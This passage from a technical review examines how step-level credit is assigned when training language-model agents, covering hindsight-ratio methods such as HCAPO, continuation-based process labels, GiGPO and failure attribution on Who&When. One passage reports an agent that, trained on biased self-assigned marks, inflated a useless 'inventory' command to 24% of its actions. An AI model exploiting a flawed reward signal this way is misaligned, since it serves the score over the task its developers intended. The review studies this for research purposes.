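HCAPO divides by the run's mean score, whereas the theory divides by the action's own probability before the outcome was known. Tan and colleagues justify the substitute with the law of total probability, under which an action's ordinary probability equals the average of its outcome-conditioned probabilities over all possible outcomes. But HCAPO averages over many actions under one outcome, so its mean need not equal the action's ordinary probability.

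The 5% discount reduces a reward by a third over eight steps, as much as the gap between the highest and lowest scores that the clipping allows. In a household task of 20 or 30 steps, an action's distance from the end can therefore outweigh its hindsight score.

An optional smoothing step averages each action's value with the next action's. Tan and colleagues added it because the model readily rated a final action, such as cleaning the object, as useful but sometimes gave low scores to the walking and opening of cupboards that the task required first. The unsmoothed scores were therefore sometimes a poor guide to what success depended on.

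### HCAPO's rule in the log-and-patch example

In the log-and-patch example, the substitute divisor ranks opening the log above applying patch A, although opening the log had no effect. This happens even if the model with the outcome in its prompt gives the true probabilities. In successful runs, the agent opened the log with probability 0.9 and applied patch A with probability 0.8. The mean for a run with both actions is 0.85, so the log scores 0.9 / 0.85 = 1.06 and patch A scores 0.8 / 0.85 = 0.94. The exact hindsight ratios are 1.0 for the log and 1.6 for patch A.

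The same calculation for all four kinds of successful run gives these scores, with the clipped value after the arrow:

| Successful run | Score for the log decision | Score for the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the log, applies A | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Opens the log, applies B | 1.64 → 1.2 | 0.36 → 0.8 |
| Skips the log, applies A | 0.22 → 0.8 | 1.78 → 1.2 |
| Skips the log, applies B | 0.67 → 0.8 | 1.33 → 1.2 |

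Opening the log always scores higher than skipping it, although the two choices are equally good. The agent opens the log in 90% of its runs, so the action is probable with or without knowledge of the outcome, and HCAPO's divisor doesn't remove this advantage. Training on these scores would strengthen the agent's habit of opening the log. Patch A scores higher than patch B when the agent has opened the log, but the two patches score the same when it has skipped it.

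The table leaves out the second stage's division by 5, which shrinks the differences but does not change the order in the first row (1.01 for the log and 0.99 for patch A). The example shows a possible failure but does not measure how often it occurs. A real model's scores may be higher or lower than the true probabilities.

### The reported gains and their baselines

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the household tasks of ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent must buy an item that matches a request. Training lasted 150 iterations, each using 16 tasks with eight runs per task. Averaged over three random seeds, their method's success rate was 91.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO, and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 66.1%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached 87.0% on ALFWorld and 68.5%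 on WebShop, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% for GRPO. The extra scoring took about 8% of the training time.

The GRPO figures come from earlier papers. Tan and colleagues copied the settings of one of these papers but did not train the baselines alongside their own method. Later papers give quite different baseline figures for the same 7B model. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) lists GRPO at 75.0% on WebShop and *GraphHCA* lists it at 75.4%, both higher than HCAPO's 73.8%.

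| Source of the baseline figures | GRPO, ALFWorld | GRPO, WebShop | GiGPO, ALFWorld | GiGPO, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 77.6% | 66.1% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| Chakrabarti and Indurthi | 83.3% | 75.0% | 94.3% | 78.4% |
| *GraphHCA* | 73.4% | 75.4% | 93.8% | 82.0% |

HCAPO's ALFWorld result is better than all of these GRPO figures by 8 to 18 percentage points. Its advantage on WebShop depends on which baseline a reader accepts.

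GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization) is a stronger baseline. It finds states that several runs passed through and compares the rewards that followed each action, without ever putting the outcome into a prompt. In Tan and colleagues' table, HCAPO leads GiGPO by 0.6 points on ALFWorld and 1.0 point on WebShop, less than the variation between seeds. On seven question-answering datasets where the agent uses a search tool, the listed 7B scores average 47.3% for HCAPO and 47.2% for GiGPO, although the paper reports an average of 48.3% for HCAPO. These results show that step-level credit can help, but GiGPO did about as well without outcome-conditioned scores.

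### What HCAPO's ablations test

An ablation removes or weakens one part of a method to find out what that part contributes. Tan and colleagues ran one by varying the weight on the second number, using the 1.5B model on ALFWorld. The success rate was 79.7% at a weight of 0.2, 84.4% at 0.5 and 87.0% at the full weight of 1. They report 72.8% for a weight of 0, but every figure in that row matches the borrowed GRPO results.

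The steady rise suggests that the added term is useful, but the term includes more than hindsight. Reducing its weight also weakens the discount, the second round of normalisation and the rule against negative values in successful runs. No ablation removes the outcome from the prompt while keeping these other parts.

Smoothing raised the 7B model's ALFWorld result from 91.4% to 96.9%, but raised the 1.5B model's only from 87.0% to 87.2%. The 7B model's gain is nearly as large as the differences between some competing methods, and it came from averaging neighbouring steps rather than from better information about the outcome.

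Tan and colleagues also report that agents trained with HCAPO took about 5.8 steps per WebShop task, compared with 7.8 for GRPO, and that the share of redundant actions fell during training. They defined an action as redundant if the model with the outcome in its prompt gave it a low score. Training directly rewards high scores, so a fall in low-scoring actions is not independent evidence that the agent dropped useless steps. The shorter runs are better evidence, because step counts don't depend on the hindsight scores. But the discount gives a success in five steps more credit than a success in ten, so it could shorten runs even if the hindsight scores were all identical.

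### Restoring the missing divisor

Chakrabarti and Indurthi score each action twice, once with the run's final observation in the prompt and once without it, and divide the first score by the second. The second score, the action's ordinary probability, doesn't require a list of alternatives because the agent has already chosen the action and only that text needs scoring. Tan and colleagues had called this probability intractable because the space of possible actions is so large.

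RELACE then divides each ratio by the run's mean ratio, clips it and multiplies it by the discounted reward. It compares the result with those of other actions taken from the same state, as GiGPO does. With true probabilities, opening the log has a ratio of 1.0 and patch A has a ratio of 1.6. Dividing by their mean of 1.3 gives 0.77 and 1.23, so patch A now ranks first. Opening and skipping the log also get equal scores, because both have a ratio of 1.0.

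With the 1.5B model, RELACE reached 96.4% on ALFWorld and 79.4% on WebShop. A component test on WebShop compared four variants:

- GiGPO, with no hindsight scores, reached 73.8%.
- Weighting rewards by the outcome-conditioned score alone reached 75.8%.
- Weighting by the ratio, but comparing each action with unweighted rewards from the same state, reached 60.9%.
- The complete method reached 79.4%.

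The increase from 75.8% to 79.4% supports dividing by the ordinary probability. But the effect of the ratios depends heavily on the rest of the method, since the same ratios seriously hurt performance, giving 60.9%, when the comparison group was on a different scale. The differences between the other variants are only moderately larger than the variation between seeds, which was 2.3 points for GiGPO and 2.7 for RELACE.

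Chakrabarti and Indurthi also tracked the two scores during training, and their results suggest that a prompted model does not supply true conditional probabilities. Over the first 50 training steps on WebShop, actions scored 0.92 on average without the outcome and 0.28 with it. True probabilities could hardly fall like this, because learning the outcome can make some of the agent's past actions less probable but should, on average, make them at least as probable as before. A more likely explanation for the drop is that the added text made the prompt unlike anything the model usually acts on. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own method. Dividing by the run's mean removes a drop that affects all actions equally, but not one that affects some kinds of action more than others.

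Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HISR*, estimate the hindsight probability with a trained model. They hide each action in a finished run and train the model to predict it from everything before and after it. They then divide the probability this model gives the real action by the probability the policy gives it. GPT-4o splits the run into segments, each corresponding to a sub-goal such as finding a cup or heating it. They train a second model to give each segment a reward, with the rewards in a run adding up to the final result. The method adds up the ratios in each segment and uses the total to scale that segment's reward.

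Using a trained model avoids the unfamiliar prompt, but this model is given much more than the outcome. After the agent opens a log, the next observation contains the log, so a good model can predict the missing action with near certainty. The ratio then mostly measures how unusual the action was, a problem Meulemans and colleagues identified when states are detailed. Adding the ratios also gives longer segments larger totals, since every ratio is positive.

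### Counting successes instead of prompting

*GraphHCA* removes the outcome from the prompt. It uses Bayes' rule to rewrite the hindsight ratio as the ratio of the success probabilities after and before the step. If each action leads to only one possible next state, and the chance of success depends only on the current state, the method only has to estimate the probability of success from each state.

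It gets these estimates by merging a group of eight runs into a graph, in which identical states share a point and each line is an action the agent took. Success has a value of 1 and failure a value of 0. The value of any other state is 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it, weighted by how often the agent went to each. The credit for a step is the change in the logarithm of this value. With plenty of runs and no 0.95 discount, the log-and-patch agent would earn no credit for opening the log and positive credit for patch A.

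The 7B model reached 96.9% on ALFWorld and 82.4% on WebShop, and computing the credit took less than 0.1% of the training time. One ablation replaced the average value of later states with the value of the best observed continuation and changed nothing else. The 1.5B model's ALFWorld result fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, which is good evidence that the averaging helps.

*GraphHCA* provides little information about a state that only one of the eight runs visited. It also treats two visits to the same web page as the same state, even if the agent remembers different things about its search. Its results provide no support for prompting a model with the outcome because, although it starts from the hindsight ratio, in practice it estimates success rates from what happened after each state.

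### Going back to sample an alternative

A recorded run often contains no alternative to the action the agent took. Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026), in *TreeHCA*, use hindsight scores to decide where in a run to collect alternatives. Their agents answer questions with the help of a search engine. After each turn, the method measures the probability the model assigns to the reference answer, which is the correct answer stored with the question. If a turn lowers this probability, the method returns to the point before that turn, samples several new actions and executes them. It then picks one at random, favouring those that raised the probability, and continues from there to the end, keeping the original run in the data.

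Favouring promising actions biases the sample, because those actions appear more often than the agent would normally choose them. Mukherjee and colleagues derive a correction that gives higher-scoring continuations less weight. If an action's score made it twice as likely to be selected, its result counts half as much. The correction is exact for one selection from a known pool of candidates. The full method applies the same form of weighting to a small tree of runs. The guarantee does not extend to that case, so the support for the method there is experimental.

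Those experiments come closer than most to isolating the hindsight scores. Using Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need more than one search, Mukherjee and colleagues replaced the rule for exploration and the rule for credit separately:

| Where to explore | How to assign credit | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight score | Inverse hindsight weights | 51.8% |
| Model's uncertainty | Inverse hindsight weights | 51.2% |
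| Model's uncertainty | Weights based on uncertainty | 50.8% |
| Hindsight score | Weights based on uncertainty | 49.6% |
| Random | Inverse hindsight weights | 49.0% |

In a test with one seed, the version with both hindsight rules beat the version with neither by 1.0 percentage point. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained the full method with three seeds, its HotpotQA results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The comparison is well designed but too small to show whether the hindsight scores were better than simply exploring where the model was unsure.

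### A model that grades its own run

In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) have the model read its whole run and mark each action +1 or −1 instead of giving a probability. Training combines these marks with the rewards from the environment.

Yao and colleagues found a bias that closely resembles the log example. In a text game about cooking, the command "inventory" lists what the agent is carrying and changes nothing. The model marked it as positive in 81% of cases. When they trained an agent on the uncorrected marks, the command grew to 24% of its actions, taking up steps the agent could have used for cooking.

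To correct the marks, they add a reward for calibration, which is highest when the model's average mark for a run is close to the run's actual score. A model that gives high marks to every action in a failed run loses this reward. For Llama-3-8B, the average success rate on validation tasks from three benchmarks was 28.2% with environmental rewards alone, 32.8% with the uncorrected marks added and 36.5% with calibration as well. Calibration also improved results for two other models.

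Calibration controls how generous the marks are overall, but not whether the right actions get them. If the model swapped a +1 for "inventory" with a −1 for picking up the knife, the average mark and the calibration reward would stay the same. Still, training with the uncorrected marks produced a better agent on average than training without marks, despite their known bias towards a useless command.

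### What a higher success rate can show

If the baseline is fair, a higher success rate is good evidence that the complete training recipe works. Someone who only wants a better shopping agent may need no other evidence. But a higher success rate is weaker evidence that the step scores identified the actions that mattered, because the recipe may work for other reasons.

HCAPO differs from GRPO in its hindsight scores, its discount, its second normalisation and its mask. The scores themselves mix information about the outcome with the model's ordinary confidence in each action. If a researcher removed the outcome from the prompt and changed nothing else, the log-and-patch agent would give its actions their ordinary probabilities, 0.9 for the log and 0.5 for patch A. Dividing these by their mean of 0.7 gives 1.29 and 0.71. HCAPO would still weight the steps differently, but the weights would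 reflect only the model's confidence. If this version trained as well as the original, including the outcome in the prompt would have contributed nothing.

A proper control would therefore withhold the outcome but keep the discount, clipping, mask and smoothing. A second control could insert the final state of an unrelated run, because any extra text may alter the model's scores. If the true outcome gave better results than both controls over several seeds, the improvement would have to come from information about how the run ended.

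RELACE's component test only partly isolates the effect of conditioning on the outcome. Removing the outcome would make its two prompts identical and every ratio 1, leaving GiGPO with smoothing and a mask. The published comparison is with ordinary GiGPO, so the 5.6-point gain on WebShop includes any effect of the smoothing and the mask.

Zhang and colleagues score steps without using outcome information. They reward an action if it reveals relevant information or completes part of the task, using rubrics that a language model wrote before training began. They report higher WebShop scores than GRPO, GiGPO and HCAPO. Agents with sparse rewards may benefit from almost any reasonable feedback on individual steps, so an improvement over GRPO is, by itself, weak evidence about where that feedback should come from.

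### Why a score can train well without ranking causes

Supporters of these methods can reply that a training signal doesn't need to rank the steps of a run by their causal effect. The mathematics of policy gradients, the family of algorithms to which GRPO belongs, supports them. At each prefix, the expected update is the average over actions of

advantage of the action × gradient of the logarithm of the action's probability

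where the gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make the action more probable. Now add the same bonus *b* to the advantage of every action available at that prefix. The expected update changes by

*b* × Σ P(*a*) × gradient of log P(*a*) = *b* × Σ gradient of P(*a*) = *b* × gradient of 1 = 0

The first equality holds because the gradient of log P(*a*) is the gradient of P(*a*) divided by P(*a*). The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and a bonus that is equal for every action cancels out. A bonus or baseline that depends only on the history before the action therefore leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged.

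Suppose a trainer adds 5 points to the score for the log decision in every run, whether the agent opens the log or skips it. That decision may now have the highest score in every transcript, far above the choice of patch, which would mislead a developer who used the scores to find the important step. But the expected update stays the same, because training compares alternatives at the same point, and the difference between the scores for opening and skipping the log has not changed. The ranking of steps within a run can change because it compares actions at different points.

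This reply is limited because the result concerns only the average update, and a large bonus can make individual updates much noisier. Clipping and masking can also break the exact cancellation. More importantly, HCAPO's hindsight score depends on the action, so it is not a baseline of this kind. In the log-and-patch example, the score favours opening the log over skipping it, which changes what the agent learns.

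Even that error doesn't necessarily lower the success rate. If opening the log makes no difference, an agent that opens it more often will fix just as many faults and only waste a little time. The harm becomes visible when a useless action takes the place of useful ones, as "inventory" did in the cooking game. An agent can therefore improve while its step scores remain wrong about what caused its successes. Checking the scores requires comparing them with the measured effects of steps.

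## Step labels from repeated continuations

A hindsight ratio estimates how good a step was from how probable it looks once the outcome is known. A more direct method is to have a model continue from just after the step several times and count how often it succeeds. Researchers developed this method for mathematical reasoning, where a step is a line of a solution and a continuation is only more text. They later applied it to agents, whose continuations also need a working environment.

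### Soft and hard labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, introduced the method to replace human annotators. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, they give a language model, which they call the completer, the problem and the solution up to and including that step. The completer finishes the solution N times, and a program checks each final answer. Two labels are possible:

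- Soft label = number of continuations that reach the correct answer / N
- Hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, otherwise 0

If three of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

Wang and colleagues ran eight continuations from each step of about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 270,000 solutions to the harder problems in MATH. They trained a process reward model on the hard labels. When they used this model to reward each step during training, Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%. A reward model that scored only whole solutions raised it to 81.8%.

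Wang and colleagues also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations, the hard labels matched the human labels for 86% of the steps. More continuations made the hard labels less accurate, which they attribute to false positives, but moved the soft labels closer to the human ones. The 86% is probably higher than usual, because the problems were easy and came from the completer's training data. When they removed those problems from the training data, the labels matched the human ones much less well.

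### The value of a prefix and the contribution of a step

A soft label estimates the value of the position after the step, meaning the chance of success from there. This value depends on everything the agent has done so far, not only the latest step. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success and makes a blunder that lowers it to 60%. Another agent has a 5% chance and takes a step that raises it to 40%. The blunder gets a soft label of about 0.6, while the helpful step gets about 0.4. With eight continuations, each step gets a hard label of 1 at least 98% of the time.

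Measuring the step's own contribution takes a second set of continuations. They can start just before the step, for a comparison with the policy's usual choice, or after a particular other action, for the step effect against that action. (The first comparison estimates the increments that He and colleagues add up to the final outcome.)

The value also depends on which model writes the continuations. Wang and colleagues used a single model, Llemma-7B, to label solutions that other models had written. Their labels show whether Llemma-7B could finish the solution from a given step, and the original model might have done better or worse.

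### When the agent recovers from an error

Suppose an agent takes a wrong step but notices and repairs the mistake in 30% of continuations. The probability that all eight continuations fail is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so the wrong step gets a positive hard label about 94% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Success rate after the step | Positive hard label, 4 continuations | 8 continuations | 16 continuations |
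|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 30% | 76% | 94% | 99.7% |

More continuations bring the soft label closer to the true success rate, but they push the hard label towards 1 for any step that leaves some chance of success. This fits the decline in accuracy that Wang and colleagues saw beyond four continuations.

Whether the positive label is a mistake depends on its use. A search program can reasonably keep a position from which the agent often recovers. But the label would mislead a developer looking for errors, or anyone who reads it as causal credit. If the agent would have succeeded 80% of the time without the wrong step, the step lowered its success rate by 50 percentage points, and the hard label does not show this loss.

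In mathematics, a continuation can also reach the right answer without correcting an earlier error, because a second error cancels the first or the model guesses. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions with correct final answers. A substantial share contained faulty steps, and the share was larger on harder problems.

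### When a sound step gets a bad label

The reverse error occurs when the step is right but the policy fails later. A coding agent might find the right file but rarely manage to write the repair. If each continuation has only a 5% chance of succeeding, all eight fail 66% of the time, and finding the file gets a hard label of 0 even though the weakness is in the agent's later work.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. Suppose a step counts as good only if at least five of eight continuations succeed. A wrong step from which the agent recovers 30% of the time now gets a positive label only 6% of the time, but so does a sound step with the same success rate. Both steps produce the same distribution of successes, so no threshold or number of continuations can separate them. Telling them apart requires reading the step or measuring the success rate before it.

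Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 and found that performance fell as the threshold rose. The original rule, which counts a step as correct if any continuation succeeds, performed best, probably because a strict threshold labels many sound steps in hard problems as incorrect.

### Continuation labels, model judgements and human labels

To compare three sources of labels, Zhang and colleagues trained process reward models on each. The continuation labels and model judgements covered the same 860,000 solutions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct made the judgements by reading each solution and checking every step. The human labels came from an existing dataset, PRM800K, and covered about 264,000 different solutions.

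The trained models were tested in two ways. In the best-of-8 test, the model scores eight solutions to a problem, and the result is how often the top-scoring solution has the right answer. In ProcessBench, the model must find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with a wrong step and its accuracy on solutions without one, so a model that calls every solution correct scores zero.

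| Source of the labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judgements | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human labels | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite order. The best-of-8 differences are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2%. The ProcessBench differences are much larger. Human labels gave the best result there with less than a third of the data, but they also covered different problems and solutions. The 6.4-point gap between continuations and model judgements is a fairer comparison because the solutions were the same.

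The two tests can disagree because best-of-8 rewards a model for predicting the final answer. A model that rejects a solution with a faulty step loses a point if the answer is right. ProcessBench contains 259 solutions from Omni-MATH, its hardest source, that have a faulty step but reach the right answer. A model trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the faulty step in 1.2% of them, compared with 28.2% for the model trained on human labels. This is the expected pattern if continuation labels often mark faulty steps as correct when they still lead to the right answer.

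Models trained on continuation labels can also reject sound solutions. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the model trained on the 860,000 solutions with continuation labels recognised only 41.3% of sound solutions as sound, compared with 97.1% for the model trained on judgements. The model trained on the Math-Shepherd data recognised 93.8% but found only 7.4% of the errors. Continuation labels can therefore make a model too harsh or too lenient, depending on the problems and the completer.

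How to combine the step scores also depends on what they measure. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, multiplying them gives a reasonable score for the whole solution. Multiplying values doesn't, because each value already takes the earlier steps into account. In the log-and-patch example, the product for the log and patch A is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, but the chance of success after both is 0.8. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on continuation labels worked better when they used only the last score, while those trained on judgements or human labels worked better with the product or minimum of the step scores.

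They kept a solution only if the continuations and the judge placed the error at the same step. About 40% of the data remained, and a model trained on it matched the judge-trained model on ProcessBench. On a larger dataset, hard and soft labels performed about equally before this filtering, but hard labels did clearly better after it. The final 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. The filtering removes errors that only one method makes, but a wrong step will pass both checks if it looks plausible to the judge and still leads to the correct answer.

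### Labels based on the change in success rate

The comparison by Zhang and colleagues left open whether continuations would do better if the label measured a change in the success rate. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, tested this. They note that the usual hard label treats a step that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% the same as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. They ran 16 continuations from each step and compared three rules:

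- Any success: the usual hard label.
- Value plus progress: the soft label plus a weighted change in the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed.
- Ratio: the success rate after the step divided by the rate before it, with a positive label if the result exceeds a threshold.

They trained two types of judge on these labels, a simple classifier and a model that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict and was trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows the judges' ProcessBench scores.

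| Judge | Any success | Value plus progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, reasons first | 53.8 | 61.9 | 60.5 |
| 7B, classifier | 38.9 | 39.7 | 35.7 |
| 1.5B, reasons first | 36.1 | 34.8 | 36.2 |
| 1.5B, classifier | 27.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 |

Measuring change helped the strongest judge by seven or eight points but did not consistently help elsewhere. The type of judge mattered more than the label. These scores measure agreement with people about where the first mistake is, so they don't directly test whether the labels capture the effects of steps.

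The ratio rule doesn't fully solve the problem that motivated it either. In one experiment, Xiong and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8, so a step would still get a positive label after a fall from 60% to 55%, which gives a ratio of 0.92. Some tolerance is necessary, because with 16 continuations from each position, the difference between two such rates has a typical error of about 17 percentage points. Even at this precision, labelling the data for the 7B model took about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors.

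Generating repeated continuations takes a lot of computation, so some researchers have looked for other sources of labels. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, regard continuation labels as a complement to labels of actual correctness, not a substitute for them. Their method uses neither continuations nor known answers. It uses the probabilities that a language model gives to "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step to score several solutions together, and trains a reward model to find the most plausible error positions. On ProcessBench, it improved accuracy by up to 15 points over the same language model judging each solution separately.

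### Promise and progress in agent tasks

A wrong line in a proof stays wrong even if the final answer is right, but many agent actions are not permanently right or wrong. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website and immediately presses the back button. They conclude that a process reward model for agents should measure how close an action brings the agent to its goal. A value is the right quantity to estimate for this purpose, and it takes recovery into account. The wrong click still matters when steps are limited. In their version of WebShop, the agent had only six turns, so clicking the wrong button and going back used a third of them.

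Xi and colleagues train their model on promise, which is the chance of success after an action, and progress, which is the change in that chance from the previous action. They motivate progress with an agent that must leave a page to log in before it can comment there. An accurate success rate would not penalise the visit to the login page, since the agent can't comment without it. The example is a better objection to measuring distance from the target page. Still, training on progress as well as promise improved results in their ablation.

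The formula for progress assumes that the environment always responds to an action in the same way. Where responses vary, measured progress also includes luck. For example, a sensible request that times out would show negative progress. Continuations that start after the recorded response have the same problem, because they all start with the timeout already in their history. To measure the action itself, each continuation would have to execute it again.

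To save computation, Xi and colleagues replaced the repeated continuations with forecasts. They recorded 16 complete runs per task and trained a model to predict, after each action, whether the run would succeed. The training target for an action combines the model's forecasts at later points in the same run with the run's actual result. The model can therefore learn from similar positions in many runs without restarting any of them.

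They compared this with 16 continuations from every step of one run per task. The continuation method used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in a grid world. The trained models then guided a search that considered several actions at each step and kept the best. With the largest search, the forecast-based model reached 76.0% on WebShop and the continuation-based model reached 70.5%. On BabyAI, they scored 89.8 and 88.3. These tests used only 100 and 90 tasks, respectively. The continuation method also used hard labels, and with 16 continuations, a step that leads to success 30% of the time almost always gets a 1. The results suggest that forecasts work better than hard labels, but don't show that forecasts work better than soft labels.

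### Comparing actions from the same state

GiGPO, the strong baseline in the training experiments, finds its comparisons among runs that the trainer has already collected. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, rejected fresh continuations from every state as too expensive. They noticed that when an agent attempts one task eight times, it often returns to the same web page or room. Their method works as follows:

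1. It gives each run the usual GRPO advantage, based on the final reward.
2. It groups all visits to an identical environment state, across runs and within them.
3. For each action taken from that state, it calculates the later reward, discounted for the number of steps until it arrived.
4. It subtracts the group's average from this figure and, in one version, divides by the standard deviation.
5. It adds the result to the run's advantage with equal weight.

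This comes closer to a step effect than a soft label does, because it compares different actions from the same position. But it judges each action only by the continuation that happened to follow it, and a later recovery can still make a mistake look like a good action. Feng and colleagues give an example from WebShop. One run clicks the wrong item on a results page, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it. Another run moves to the next page of results and fails.

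Suppose the discount is 5% per step. The wrong click comes three steps before the purchase and gets 0.95³ = 0.86. The right click comes one step before it and gets 0.95. Moving to the next page gets 0. The average is 0.60, so the advantages of the three steps are +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60. The ranking is correct, but the wrong click gets substantial positive credit for a success that followed from correcting it. Without the discount, the wrong and right clicks would get equal credit. Over many runs, the average for the wrong click would reflect how often the agent recovers, which is the click's value under that policy.

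As in *GraphHCA*, matching the web page ignores what the agent remembers. If inspecting the wrong item helps the agent choose better when it returns to the page, the correct click gets credit for what the agent learned earlier.

In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the groups contained at least two visits. Early in training, many groups were large because the agent looped. Later, most contained six to eight visits because all eight runs were following much the same path. If all the runs take the same action from a state, the group has no other action to compare it with, and any difference in reward reflects what happened afterwards.

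Feng and colleagues trained GRPO and GiGPO with the same settings over three seeds. With the 7B model, GRPO succeeded on 77.6% of ALFWorld tasks and 66.1% of WebShop tasks, while GiGPO without the standard deviation succeeded on 90.2% and 75.2%. Removing either the run-level or the step-level advantage clearly lowered the 1.5B model's performance. These results are good evidence that local comparisons improve training. The comparisons added about half a second to a training iteration of roughly six minutes.

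The method depends on states recurring exactly. If none do, it reduces to GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states instead, and *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) groups states that are equivalent in meaning. Looser matching provides more comparisons but increases the risk that matched states differ in ways that affect success.

### Resampling a sentence and comparing the answers

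In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used continuations to find which sentences in a model's written reasoning influence its answer. For each sentence, they collected 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence at that point and carried on. They then compared the two distributions of final answers, a comparison that hard and soft labels don't include.

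A new sentence often repeats the old one in other words, which would hide the old sentence's influence. They therefore keep only replacements that a text-similarity measure rates as different in meaning. This changes what the old sentence is compared with. For patch A, the comparison would be with patch B instead of a fresh draw, and the effect would be 60 points instead of 30.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They used one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. Sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered an earlier idea influenced the answer more than those in which it recalled facts or calculated.

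One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began with five digits of four bits each, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The success rate of the continuations fell over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. An older test, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, missed sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the planned calculation. Across the 20 solutions, the older test gave the most weight to calculations, even though an earlier plan may already have made them almost certain.

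The measure of influence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. It is never negative, so a sentence that makes a correct answer more likely can score the same as one that makes it less likely. A sentence that changes the answer from one wrong number to another also scores highly, though it has no effect on success. Measuring a sentence's causal effect on success would require comparing the success rates in the two sets of continuations.

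The design also takes a lot of computation. An average solution had 144 sentences, so running 100 continuations from each sentence would take more than 14,000 continuations per solution. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully account for answers the model could reach by several routes or formally examine error correction. If the model would have found the decimal method a few sentences later anyway, replacing the sentence that introduced it would barely change the answers. A false statement that the model reliably corrects would also appear unimportant, even though a reader would rightly mark it as an error.

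## Annotations made by reading finished transcripts

In failure attribution, a person or a language model reads the transcript of a failed run and names the step responsible. Unlike continuation labels, this requires no new runs of the agent. Many of the failed runs involve several agents, so the reader also names the agent at fault. In such runs, one agent, the orchestrator, typically makes a plan and instructs others that browse the web, open files or write code.

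*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turned this task into a benchmark called Who&When, which much of the later work uses.

### The Who&When dataset

The dataset contains 184 failed attempts at questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of real-world questions for AI assistants. An algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled a team of agents for each question, and these teams made 126 of the attempts, none longer than 10 steps. Magentic-One, a system of five agents that its developers designed by hand, made the other 58, which have between 5 and 130 steps.

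Three experts in AI agents annotated the runs in three rounds. They first divided the transcripts among themselves. For each run, one expert named an agent and a step, gave a reason, and marked the label if they were unsure of it. The three then discussed the doubtful labels until they all agreed. Finally, each expert checked another's labels, and they discussed any problems. If an agent had failed to find something online, the annotator also had to visit the website to see whether the information was there. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run.

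The annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which later re-examined some of the labels, puts the average initial disagreement at about 20%. That figure covers only the doubtful labels, because the annotators did not vote on the others. For those, one expert chose a step and another reviewed the choice, which can catch mistakes but doesn't show how often two experts would independently pick the same step.

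### What counts as a decisive error

Zhang and colleagues call a step in a failed run a decisive error if the run would succeed after replacing the mistaken action at that step with a correct one and keeping everything before it the same. The label is the earliest such step.

This definition is causal because it depends on what would happen if the step were changed. But in all three annotation rounds, the annotators judged this from the transcript without running the corrected version. A model that agrees with them has therefore matched their reading of the run, which nobody has checked against a rerun.

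The definition is also unclear about what follows the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues' formula adjusts the later actions "to ensure correctness". *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the system continue on its own from the corrected step, so it may make further mistakes.

The two versions can point to different steps. Suppose an agent misspells a search term at step 3, fixes it at step 4 and misreads a crucial figure at step 9. If all later actions become correct, correcting step 3 produces a success, so the harmless misspelling is the earliest decisive error. If the system carries on by itself after step 3 is corrected, it will probably misread the figure again, so the decisive error is the misreading at step 9.

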